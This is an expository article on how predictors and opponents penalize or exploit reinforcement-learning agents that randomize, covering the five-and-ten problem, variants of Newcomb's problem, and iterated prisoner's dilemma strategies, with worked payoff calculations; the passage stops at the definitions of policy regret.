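# Predictors and Opponents That Penalize or Exploit Randomizing Agents

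## Why learning agents randomize, and what a predictor can see

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs that repeatedly choose actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and adjust their choices to collect more reward. An agent usually starts out not knowing what its actions will lead to, and it can find out only by trying them. Most learning agents therefore take a random action now and then, sometimes one that looks bad on the evidence so far. In an ordinary environment, the agent loses a little reward by doing this but gains information.

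The tradeoffs of randomizing change when the environment contains a predictor that models the agent, such as a person who has learned its habits or a rival program with a copy of its source code. The predictor may withhold a reward because the agent might act randomly. It may also punish random actions, or arrange for the agent to learn something false from its random trials. Decision theorists, game theorists and machine learning researchers have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly using different terms.

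### Policies, actions and the exploration step

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that policy π assigns to action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Any other policy chooses its action at random in at least some states, and the action drawn in a given round is the realized action. An agent that goes left 95% of the time and right 5% of the time can go left on Monday and right on Tuesday without changing its policy.

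The simplest common way to build randomness into a learner is the ε-greedy rule. For each action the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow, for instance the average of what that action has paid so far. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With probability ε, the exploration rate, an exploration step overrides that choice and draws an action at random. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the resulting policy, with |A| for the number of actions:

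π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the action with the highest estimate

π(a | s) = ε/|A| for every other action

The first line includes the extra ε/|A| because a random draw sometimes lands on the best-looking action. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action it judges best with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The deviation probability δ, the chance that the agent doesn't take the best-looking action, is therefore ε/2 in the two-action case. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) instead draws only among the *other* actions in the exploration step, so ε = 0.1 means a 10% chance of deviating, and a loss calculated under one convention is off by a factor of two under the other.

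The softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann exploration, randomizes without a separate exploration step. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and the "temperature" τ sets how random the agent is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares softmax at τ = 1 with ε-greedy at ε = 0.1. When the estimates for two actions are 4.90 and 5.10, softmax splits its choices 45% to 55%. When they are 1 and 9, softmax almost never takes the worse action. The ε-greedy agent takes the worse action 5% of the time in both cases, however large the gap between the estimates. Designers often shrink ε over time, since an agent with a constant ε never stops exploring.

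### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that explores only when its own estimates recommend it can go wrong, as the five-and-ten problem shows. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this problem to introduce the difficulties of agents that reason about themselves. In the problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

Suppose that through some early accident the agent estimates the ten at $0. It takes the five, receives $5 as expected, and keeps taking the five. It learns nothing about the ten, so its error would remain even after a million rounds. With an exploration step at ε = 0.1, the agent takes the ten about once in twenty rounds, and its estimate of the ten starts to rise the first time it does. Once it has learned which bill is better, it averages 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $5 = $9.75 a round. It gives up an average of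 25 cents a round because it continues the exploration that corrected its mistake.

Careful reasoning can produce the false belief, as it does in the version of the problem on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each action leads to. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten.

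Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0." If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this by examining its own code. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. More thinking time makes this worse, because the agent finds the proof only if it searches long enough.

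Agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it will not take the ten, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what would happen if it did. A little uncertainty makes the calculation well defined, but the answer can still be unreasonable. In MIRI's example, an agent always goes left and believes that it could go right only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because an agent with damaged circuits would do badly at everything.

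The exploration step has to force the agent to try the ten, because the agent's own estimates always rank taking it below the alternative. The agent also has to be unable to predict when this will happen. If it could tell exploration rounds from ordinary ones, it could treat them as a separate case and apply nothing it learned from them to ordinary rounds.

Much of the theoretical work on self-reasoning agents uses logical inductors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a given program will output, well before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in a market of simulated traders. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, an algorithm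 counts as a logical inductor if no trader with limited risk and an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices. A logical inductor does not make decisions, so researchers build an agent around one. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, according to the market's prices *given that* the agent takes that action. This agent also faces the five-and-ten problem. Bets on the reward given that the agent takes the ten are void whenever it takes the five, so a rich trader can hold that conditional price near zero indefinitely without losing money. The usual fix is an exploration step that takes any action whose market probability has fallen below ε.

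### Newcomb's problem and Newcomblike decision processes

So far, the ten-dollar bill has been worth ten dollars whatever the agent's habits are. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the payoff can depend on how the agent tends to choose. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. Beforehand, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the player to take both. In Nozick's own statement of the problem, the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the player to randomize. The contents are fixed by the time the player chooses, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box holds. Yet players whom the predictor correctly expects to take only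 the opaque box leave with $1,000,000, while those it correctly expects to take both leave with $1,000.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turned this kind of situation into a general model. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for moving from one state to the next, a rule R for rewards, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The next state s′ depends on the current state s and the action a, and the reward depends on s, a and s′. In a Newcomblike decision process, both rules also depend on the agent's policy π, so they become T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π). Two agents can therefore take the same action in the same state, arrive in the same next state, and receive different rewards because they had different probabilities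 of taking other actions.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. Let p be the probability with which the policy takes only the opaque box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Taking both pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise. Under any fixed policy, then, taking both boxes is worth exactly 5 more. The average reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

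which is highest at p = 1, when the agent always takes one box. A learner that compares actions sees an advantage in taking both, while a designer who compares policies would have the agent take one. The stakes differ from Nozick's: here the sure gain from the second box is half the size of the predictor's prize, where in the dollar version it is a thousandth. Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of standard learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning policies that take only actions that are best for an agent following that very policy. In Newcomb's problem that means taking both boxes.

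The practical example in their paper is a cautious self-driving car. If the car chose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers could not tell which, careful days would presumably bring fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips, and a learner would conclude that careful driving is better. But if a large fleet of these cars always drove carefully and other drivers found out, people would cut in front of them and ignore their right of way. Trips would get much longer, and some of the safety gain would disappear. The experiment measured careful *actions* among drivers who had no reason to expect them, which is poor evidence about a careful *policy* that everyone knows.

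Bell and colleagues cite reports of such bullying going back to 2016, and newer anecdotal evidence is consistent with them. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver named Rojas says she goes first at stop signs even without the right of way, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop." She is responding to the cars' policy of yielding rather than to any single act of yielding. Waymo has been changing that policy. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes an effort to make the cars more "confidently assertive", though its example, a car that crosses a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck, has more to do with traffic flow than with bullying. Bell and colleagues do not simply use game theory, which would have the other side choose its best possible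 reply, because people on the road, like Rojas, act on a rough idea of what the car does and may reason badly about rare crashes.

Standard learners can do very poorly when rewards depend on the policy in this way. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of environments that run a copy of the agent and base rewards on what the copy does. In one of them, the agent moves through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives it −1 if it would have pushed and +1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 a turn, and never pushing averages +0.5. Four widely used learning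 algorithms, run for 100,000 steps, averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. Each push earned an immediate reward, while the penalties for tending to push came in the rooms without buttons.

### What an opponent may know

"Predictor" can mean anything from a driver with a hunch to a program that runs an exact copy of the agent. For an agent that randomizes, what matters is which of the following the opponent knows:

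1. the policy's probabilities only, with no information about how a particular draw will fall;
2. the realized action, after the agent has taken it but before the opponent replies;
3. the random draw in advance, and with it the action the agent is about to take;
4. whether the action came from the exploration step.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the difference between knowing an agent's probabilities and knowing its choice in advance. Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, who can analyze the robot first. The robot uses an internal random number generator to pick each throw with probability one third. If the analysis gives Alice only the probabilities, it doesn't help her, because she is equally likely to win, lose or tie whatever she throws. If she can predict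 the generator's output, she can win every round.

It also matters when Bob randomizes. Suppose he builds three robots, one that always throws rock, one that always throws paper and one that always throws scissors, and picks one at random before Alice inspects it. His overall odds are the same as before, but the robot Alice inspects has a deterministic policy, so she can predict its throw even if her analysis yields only probabilities.

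An opponent can learn the probabilities by reading the agent's source code. Bell and colleagues point out that if the exact figures are too hard to extract, the opponent can run the agent repeatedly and count how often it takes each action. One of Alexander and colleagues' environments rewards determinism, and tests for it by calling the agent's action function redundantly and comparing the answers. With only a few calls, this test usually misses rare exploration. If δ = 0.05, two independent calls disagree only 9.5% of the time, while thirty calls produce at least one disagreement about 79% of the time.

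Seeing the agent's actual action helps an opponent that moves after the agent. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the other's hand before throwing does as well as one who predicted it. In Newcomb's problem, seeing the action doesn't help the predictor, because it has already filled the box or left it empty. Over many rounds, an observer can also estimate the agent's probabilities from its past actions. For example, an agent with δ = 0.05 deviates in about one round out of twenty.

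An opponent could plausibly know the draw in advance, because computers commonly produce "random" numbers by a deterministic calculation from a starting value. These pseudorandom numbers look random to an observer with limited computing power, but an opponent that can rerun the calculation knows the draw. Bell and colleagues think it is more realistic for AI to assume that a predictor with the source code can forecast the probabilities but not the draw. In most philosophical versions of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy, and the player has no way to randomize unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version.

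An opponent often cannot tell from an action alone whether the exploration step produced it. The earlier ε-greedy agent, with two actions and ε = 0.1, explores in 10% of rounds, and in half of those it draws the action it would have taken anyway. If the agent takes the worse-looking action, an opponent that knows its estimates can be sure that it explored. If the agent takes the better-looking one, the chance that exploration produced it is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. To know in every round, the opponent needs to see the program's internal workings or its random numbers. It can then reward an action that the agent chose on its estimates and punish the same action when the exploration step picked it. A softmax agent has no separate exploration step to detect, because all its randomness comes from one draw over all the actions.

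## What a small chance of the wrong action costs against a predictor

An agent that takes the five-dollar bill by mistake once in twenty rounds loses, on average, a twentieth of the difference between the two bills per round. If it explores half as often, it loses half as much. Against a predictor, the loss may not be proportional to the chance of a mistake, because a predictor that knows this chance can base the payoff on it in many ways. In Newcomb's problem, the same 1% chance of taking the wrong action can earn the agent a few extra dollars or cost it nearly a million, depending on which rule the predictor uses.

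### Nozick's rule against randomizers

In the first endnote of Nozick's 1969 paper, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to "consciously randomize", for example by flipping a coin or by letting the choice depend on whether the next object in view is blue. The rule became part of the problem statement in 1974, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Martin Gardner gave mostly to Nozick's reply to readers' letters. There it covers any choice that the player bases on "some random event".

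Nozick doesn't explain the rule in either place, but it fairly clearly prevents players from avoiding the usual argument for taking one box by randomizing. That argument depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxers average R × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers do better only when R is above 0.5005. If a player decides by tossing a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee, R is 0.5 and the argument no longer applies.

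A biased coin undermines the dilemma in a subtler way. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Radford Neal (2026) imagines that half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, and always predicts the likelier choice, is right 80% of the time. But players who have settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expected them to take one box, so they know the million is there however the coin lands. The prediction is certain to be right if they end up taking one box and wrong if they take both. The dilemma depends on the player's choice being evidence about what is in the box, which it isn't for these players.

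Nozick's rule stops such players from profiting and fits how he treated other attempts to outwit the predictor. Gardner's column reported that five of the first 148 letters about the problem recommended some form of cheating. Some other readers planned to settle on one box while the predictor was still gathering data and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor.

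### One agent, four predictors

Suppose an agent judges that taking one box is best, but its exploration step makes it take both boxes with probability δ = 0.01. The predictor knows δ, perhaps from the source code, but can't foresee the draw in any particular round. If the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q, the agent's expected payoff in dollars is

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × δ.

The second term, $10, is the average income from the transparent box. An agent that never explored would get $1,000,000 from any of the four predictors below, which differ only in how q depends on δ.

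**The proportional predictor** fills the box with the same probability that the agent takes one box, so q = 1 − δ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, uses this rule to show that flipping a coin does not avoid the paradox. The expected payoff is 1,000,000 − 999,000δ, or $990,010 when δ = 0.01. Each percentage point of deviation costs $9,990.

Hardly any of that cost falls in the rounds when the agent explores. The box is empty in 1% of all rounds, and in most of those the agent did what it judged best. The agent averages $990,000 when it one-boxes and $991,000 when it two-boxes, so a learner that compared the two would wrongly conclude that exploring increases its earnings.

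**The majority predictor** fills the box if the agent is more likely than not to take only that box. At δ = 0.01 the box is always full, and the expected payoff is $1,000,010. Randomizing now raises the expected payoff, and a higher chance of taking both boxes raises it further, as long as that chance stays below 50%. The forum post *Cheating Omega* ("Omega" is a common nickname for the predictor) proposes tossing two quantum coins and taking both boxes only if both land tails. The player then takes one box with probability 0.75, so one-boxing is the best forecast, and the average payoff is $1,000,250. A player who took both boxes with probability just under 0.5 would average almost $1,000,500.

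The two-coin player keeps its advantage if the predictor is less reliable. When Omega reverses 1% of its forecasts at random, the two-coin player averages $990,250, a consistent one-boxer $990,000, and a consistent two-boxer $11,000. The two-coin player still averages $250 more than the one-boxer when Omega reverses 49.9% of its forecasts.

Choosing the more accurate predictor does not close this loophole, because the majority predictor, which rewards randomizing, is more accurate than the proportional predictor. It is right 99% of the time against an agent with δ = 0.01, compared with about 98% for the proportional predictor, and 75% of the time against the two-coin player, compared with 62.5%. An engineer who wanted the most accurate possible forecasts of a randomizing agent would therefore build the majority predictor.

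Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for any δ strictly between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.01, the agent's expected payoff is $10. Exploring less lowers the payoff, because the box is still empty and the agent takes the $1,000 less often. At δ = 0.0001, it averages ten cents. An agent that always took both boxes would get $1,000. If a designer couldn't remove the exploration step, the best remaining option would be to reverse the agent's preference, so that it took both boxes 99% of the time and averaged $990.

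Nozick's wording leaves some doubt about how the rule applies to an ε-greedy agent. With two actions, δ = 0.01 means that the agent explores in 2% of rounds. A predictor that could foresee those rounds might empty the box only then, and the agent would average 0.98 × $1,000,000 + 0.02 × $500 = $980,010. The Troll Bridge thought experiment relies on this kind of penalty. The $10 figure instead assumes that the predictor considers the policy as a whole.

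**The tolerance predictor** fills the box as long as δ is below some threshold. The rule comes from the comments on *Cheating Omega*, where one commenter suggested that Omega fill the box only for players who take one box with probability 1. A reply pointed out that nobody could qualify, since any player might die before choosing, and the requirement was lowered to a probability above 99.95%. Under that version, an agent with δ = 0.01 gets $10 on average, as it would from Nozick's predictor. With a 5% threshold, it would average $1,000,010.

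| Predictor | δ = 0 | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $1,000,000 | $999,900.10 | $990,010 | $750,250 |
| Majority | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000.10 | $1,000,010 | $1,000,250 |
| Nozick's | $1,000,000 | $0.10 | $10 | $250 |
| Tolerance (δ below 0.0005) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000.10 | $10 | $250 |

### Continuous and discontinuous penalties

Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process continuous if its rules for rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy. Roughly, a small enough change in the agent's probabilities makes only a small change in what happens to it. The proportional predictor meets this condition. Raising δ from 0 to 0.0001 costs the agent $99.90, and raising it a tenth as far costs a tenth as much.

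The other three predictors are discontinuous, because at some value of δ the box goes from certainly full to certainly empty. They follow the same rule with different tolerances, which are one half for the majority predictor and zero for Nozick's. An agent that explores 1% of the time will still find the box full with the majority predictor, but any exploration at all leads Nozick's predictor to leave it empty.

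A continuous problem also always has a best policy, and Bell and colleagues prove that it always has a ratifiable one too. A discontinuous problem may have neither. For example, there is no best policy against the majority predictor if it leaves the box empty when the two choices are exactly equally likely. Then δ = 0.49 earns $1,000,490 and δ = 0.499 earns $1,000,499, but δ = 0.5 earns only $500. For any δ below one half, a slightly larger δ that is still below one half earns more.

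Bell and colleagues concentrate on continuous problems partly because they expect many realistic environments to be continuous. This focus is reasonable, since a predictor that estimates the agent's probabilities by running it repeatedly, for instance, responds to them gradually. But continuity protects an exploring agent less than it might seem to, because a continuous penalty can still be very steep. If the chance of a full box fell smoothly from 1 at δ = 0 to 0 at δ = 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.01 would still get $10.

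### Exploration that fades

If exploration greatly reduces an agent's reward, an obvious remedy is to explore less as the agent learns. How quickly it can cut back depends on why it explores. An agent built around a logical inductor explores so that rich traders lose money when they hold down the price of a good action, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agent has to keep exploring forever to bankrupt every such trader, however rich.

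An exploration rate of 2⁻ⁿ in round n falls too fast. The rates ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so the agent can expect to explore only once in total, and a trader with enough money can absorb the loss. A rate of 1/n also falls towards zero, but the sum of the rates grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. Researchers call such a schedule density-zero exploration, because the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks towards zero even though the number of exploration rounds keeps growing.

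The 1/n schedule can fail when some rounds matter more than others. If the important decisions fall in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the rates in those rounds are ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, which is the schedule that fades too fast. A trader could bet against good actions in just those rounds and lose only a limited amount.

The refined schedule protects every set of rounds that a trader could pick out this way. Traders must be efficiently computable, so the schedule only needs to cover sets that an efficient program can identify. The designer gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. If round n is the k-th member of X, the set adds p(X)/k to that round's exploration rate. Within any set, the rates add up to at least p(X) × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit. The overall rate still falls to zero, because each set's contribution does and the weights are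 fixed.

This is a guarantee about the very long run. If the powers of two had a weight of 0.1, they would by themselves contribute one expected exploration only after more than 12,000 of these rounds, and by then the round number would have over 3,700 digits.

Delayed feedback can also break the natural proof that the agent never stops exploring. The proof supposes that exploration does stop, and shows that a trader could then get rich by selling shares in the statement "the agent explores in this round", which the market prices at around 1/n even though they never pay out after a certain point. But if the market learns only much later whether the agent explored, a trader that keeps selling in the meantime may face unlimited potential debt. A trader that waits for old bets to settle before making new ones makes so few sales, at such low prices, that its total profit stays limited. The proof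 works again under the modest assumption that, for infinitely many of the rounds in question, the answer arrives after a predictable delay. The agent then explores infinitely often in those rounds, which is enough for the argument.

How much an agent loses with such a schedule depends heavily on the predictor. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem against a predictor that responds to its probabilities in each round, and explores with probability 1/n in round n. When it explores, it picks either choice with equal probability, so its chance of deviating in round n is 1/(2n). These chances add up to 3.74 over the 1,000 rounds.

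Against the proportional predictor, the agent loses 999,000 × 3.74, or about $3.74 million, out of a possible $1 billion. A constant δ of 0.01 would have cost it $9.99 million. The advantage of a fading δ grows with time, and over a million rounds the average loss is only about $7 a round. The refined schedule's rate also falls to zero, so its average loss does too, though more slowly.

Against Nozick's predictor, the agent finds the opaque box empty in all 1,000 rounds. It collects about $3,743, all from the transparent box, instead of the $1 billion it could have earned by always taking only the opaque box. A constant δ of 0.01 would have earned $10,000, and always taking both boxes would have earned $1 million. The schedule that fades too fast to work against the traders is still too slow for this predictor, and earns about $500. To collect the million in the opaque box, the agent must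 stop exploring completely at some definite point, after which a trader can keep a good action's price down without any risk.

The tolerance predictor with the 99.95% requirement falls in between. The deviation probability first drops below 0.0005 in round 1,001, so the agent loses nearly everything in each of the first 1,000 rounds and nothing afterwards.

These sums assume that a deviation in one round doesn't affect later rounds. If a single deviation did permanent damage, an agent on the 1/n schedule would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds unharmed, and exploring forever would make the damage certain.

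### Is a penalty on randomizing a fair test?

An agent that does badly against Nozick's predictor may not be at fault. Neal calls the rule against randomizing an "unmotivated restriction". People often randomize in games, and Neal finds penalizing them for it about as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deciding. Neal adds that the issue rarely matters in the standard problem, because the usual arguments favor one choice outright and give the player no reason to toss a coin. This reasoning doesn't apply to a learning agent, which randomizes to learn even when it firmly favors one choice.

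Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, objects more specifically that the rule "violates algorithm-independence", the principle that a fair problem should reward agents for what they choose, whatever procedure they use to choose it. The entry suggests replacing the rule with the assumption that Omega can predict coin flips.

With this change, an agent with δ = 0.01 gets $1,000,000 in the 99% of rounds in which it takes one box and $1,000 in the other 1%. Its average is $990,010, the same as with the proportional predictor. But its two-boxing rounds now pay $999,000 less than its one-boxing rounds, whereas with the proportional predictor they looked $1,000 better. Even a learner that only compares actions would therefore learn to take one box.

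In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagines a player who has faced Newcomb's problem 20,000 times, each time deciding at the last moment, "often as randomly as I could". A predictor named Professor Laplace has foreseen every choice correctly. If even a hundred of those choices had depended on fair coins that the professor couldn't foresee, the chance of a perfect record would have been less than one in 10³⁰. So the professor could predict the player's choices, even if they felt random to the player. Neal gives the everyday example of a player who decides by whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Hardly anyone knows the answer offhand, but it was settled long before the game.

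Leslie explains that the professor predicts the player's choice using a computer model of the player that runs faster than the player does. Leslie admits that such a model would be extraordinarily hard to build. Trivial things in the room could sway an attempt to choose at random, so the model would have to include the surroundings in immense detail. Scanning the brain closely enough might destroy it. Tiny errors could grow quickly, and if quantum physics leaves some events undecided until they happen, the professor could not know them in advance.

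*Cheating Omega* relies on this last possibility. It concedes that a sufficiently advanced predictor could reproduce a pseudorandom sequence, so it requires hardware that measures quantum events. Since such devices exist, it argues, a decision theory that takes one box without committing to use them misses out on free money. The arithmetic shows that the proposal works against the majority predictor. But as one commenter pointed out, Omega's predictions are then not as good as the problem stipulates. Omega is supposed never to have been wrong, and it couldn't have kept that record against players with quantum coins.

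In the same discussion, another commenter suggested that Omega could remove a share of the money equal to the player's chance of taking both boxes, which would have the same average effect as the proportional rule. Someone replied that this would be a different game, because Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty. That fairly describes the original problem, but it doesn't show that the majority rule is the right one to assume. The original problem doesn't specify what Omega does when a player is 75% likely to take one box, except in Nozick's endnote, where the opaque box is left empty.

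*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes the best case for allowing the penalty. In its example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding $3, and the buyer loses 25 cents on average. If the seller has filled one box, a buyer who chooses between the boxes by flipping an unpredictable coin finds the $3 half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents.

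The seller can respond by filling neither box when she expects the buyer to randomize. She needs to predict only that the buyer will use a coin, not how it will land, and Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this decision should be as predictable as any other. A randomizing buyer now loses the full $1, so the best policy is not to buy. But no policy is ratifiable. A buyer who expects to randomize would rather not buy. A buyer who expects not to buy should conclude that both boxes are full, and would then rather buy. A buyer who expects to buy a particular box would rather buy the other.

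Neal's comparison with logarithms doesn't fit this case, because the seller has no reason to care about logarithms, whereas a buyer who flips a coin takes away her profit, which her rule protects. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who watches the buyer and empties the boxes if the buyer takes out a coin. The buyer's loss is then an ordinary consequence of something the buyer did, and it is hard to see how it would be unfair.

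Arbital's complaint is harder to answer, and the answer depends on what counts as the agent's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some problems prove little, since for any decision theory someone could invent a problem that rewards agents just for using a different one. If an agent's choice is the action it takes, a penalty on randomizing looks like such a problem, because two agents can take the same box and get different amounts. If its choice is a policy, the penalty applies to what it chose. An ε-greedy agent and a softmax agent that both deviate 1% of the time have the same policy here, and a predictor that looks only at the policy treats them alike. Treating the policy as the choice seems more natural for an agent with an exploration step, because somebody chose the exploration rate and could have set it to zero.

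Nozick's wording doesn't quite fit this defense, because whether a player randomizes "consciously" depends on how the player thinks. The seller's rule requires only a forecast of whether the buyer's choice would depend on the coin flip. Taken literally, both rules also require the predictor to distinguish a deviation probability of zero from one in a billion. Nobody could do that by watching the agent play, but someone with its source code might only have to find the exploration step.

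## Opponents that remember and punish exploratory moves

Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty because an agent might explore. Many opponents instead respond only to what the agent has already done. They do not penalize the agent until it first deviates, but a single exploratory move can then affect every later round.

### Two tit-for-tat players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* lists as the most common, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting in any single round, but players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for it. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first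 round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and each get 3 a round.

Suppose one of them is a learner whose exploration step flips its move with probability δ, while the other copies without error. The table shows how one round leads to the next, with C for cooperate, D for defect and the learner's move first.

| This round | Learner's payoff | Next round if the learner copies (1 − δ) | Next round if it deviates (δ) |
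|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | CC | DC |
| CD | 0 | DC | CC |
| DC | 5 | CD | DD |
| DD | 1 | DD | CD |

Each outcome appears once in the third column and once in the fourth, so the probabilities leading into it add up to (1 − δ) + δ = 1. So if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, the probabilities converge to this even split wherever the game starts. Both players therefore average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 in the long run, however small δ is. Two players who chose each move by tossing a coin would get the same average, a comparison that *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also makes.

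When the learner defects once by accident, the opponent retaliates in the next round, just as the learner goes back to cooperating. The learner then copies the retaliation, and the two take turns defecting, for an average payoff of 2.5 a round. This continues until the learner deviates again, which is roughly equally likely to restore cooperation or start mutual defection. Mutual defection also lasts until the next deviation, so exploration both destroys cooperation and makes recovery possible.

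Exploring less lengthens each of these phases, from about 100 rounds at δ = 0.01 to about 10,000 at δ = 0.0001, without changing their shares of the total. A smaller δ still helps a lot in a short game. Starting from cooperation, a learner with δ = 0.01 averages about 2.78 over the first 100 rounds but only 2.26 over the first 10,000. With δ = 0.0001, it would average about 2.77 over the first 10,000 rounds.

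The learner's own habit of retaliating is half of the problem. If it cooperated in every round except when it deviated, each deviation would gain it 2 points and lose it 3 in the next round. It would average about 3 − δ, so its loss would again be proportional to δ.

### Forgiving and unforgiving opponents

An opponent can also break the cycle by playing generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected. If it forgives one defection in ten, a tit-for-tat learner with δ = 0.01 averages 2.93 instead of 2.25. But if it forgives more than a third of defections, a learner that usually cooperates can raise its average by occasionally defecting, because it gains 2 points from a single defection and then loses 3 only if the opponent retaliates.

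At the other extreme is Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as "highly sensitive to false defection signals", and an exploratory defection is one of these, since it is no guide to what the learner will do next. Cooperation lasts about 1/δ rounds on average. That is 2/ε rounds for an ε-greedy learner with two actions. Once it ends, the learner gets at most 1 a round. The long-run averages compare as follows:

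| Opponent | Learner, apart from deviations | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | always cooperates | 2.99 | 2.9999 |
| Forgives one defection in ten | tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.9993 |
| Tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Grim Trigger | tit-for-tat | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* gives some reason to think that unforgiving strategies can persist in a group even though they score poorly against each other. It calculates payoffs for 26 deterministic strategies in a version of the game in which the players take turns and make errors. Two Grim players score 28.1 each over a game, two tit-for-tat players 104.5, and two Forgiver players 174.8. But only Grim and unconditional defection are strict equilibria, meaning that when both players use one of them, either player would do worse by switching alone to any other strategy on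 the list.

Cooperation can also be an equilibrium in these alternating games if players forgive with the right probability and errors are rare enough. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, the error rate must be below ½(1 − c/b), where c is what a player loses by cooperating and b is what the other player gains. If b is three times c, the limit is one third, which is far above a sensible exploration rate.

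### Policy regret

Researchers usually judge a learner in such games by its regret, the gap between its total reward and what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the learner. Let rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the reward in round t if the learner's actions so far are x₁ to xₜ, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the actions it really took. Over T rounds, with E for the average over the learner's random draws, the two measures are

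ordinary regret = max over y of E[ Σ rₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) − Σ rₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ]

policy regret = max over y of Σ rₜ(y, …, y) − E[ Σ rₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ]

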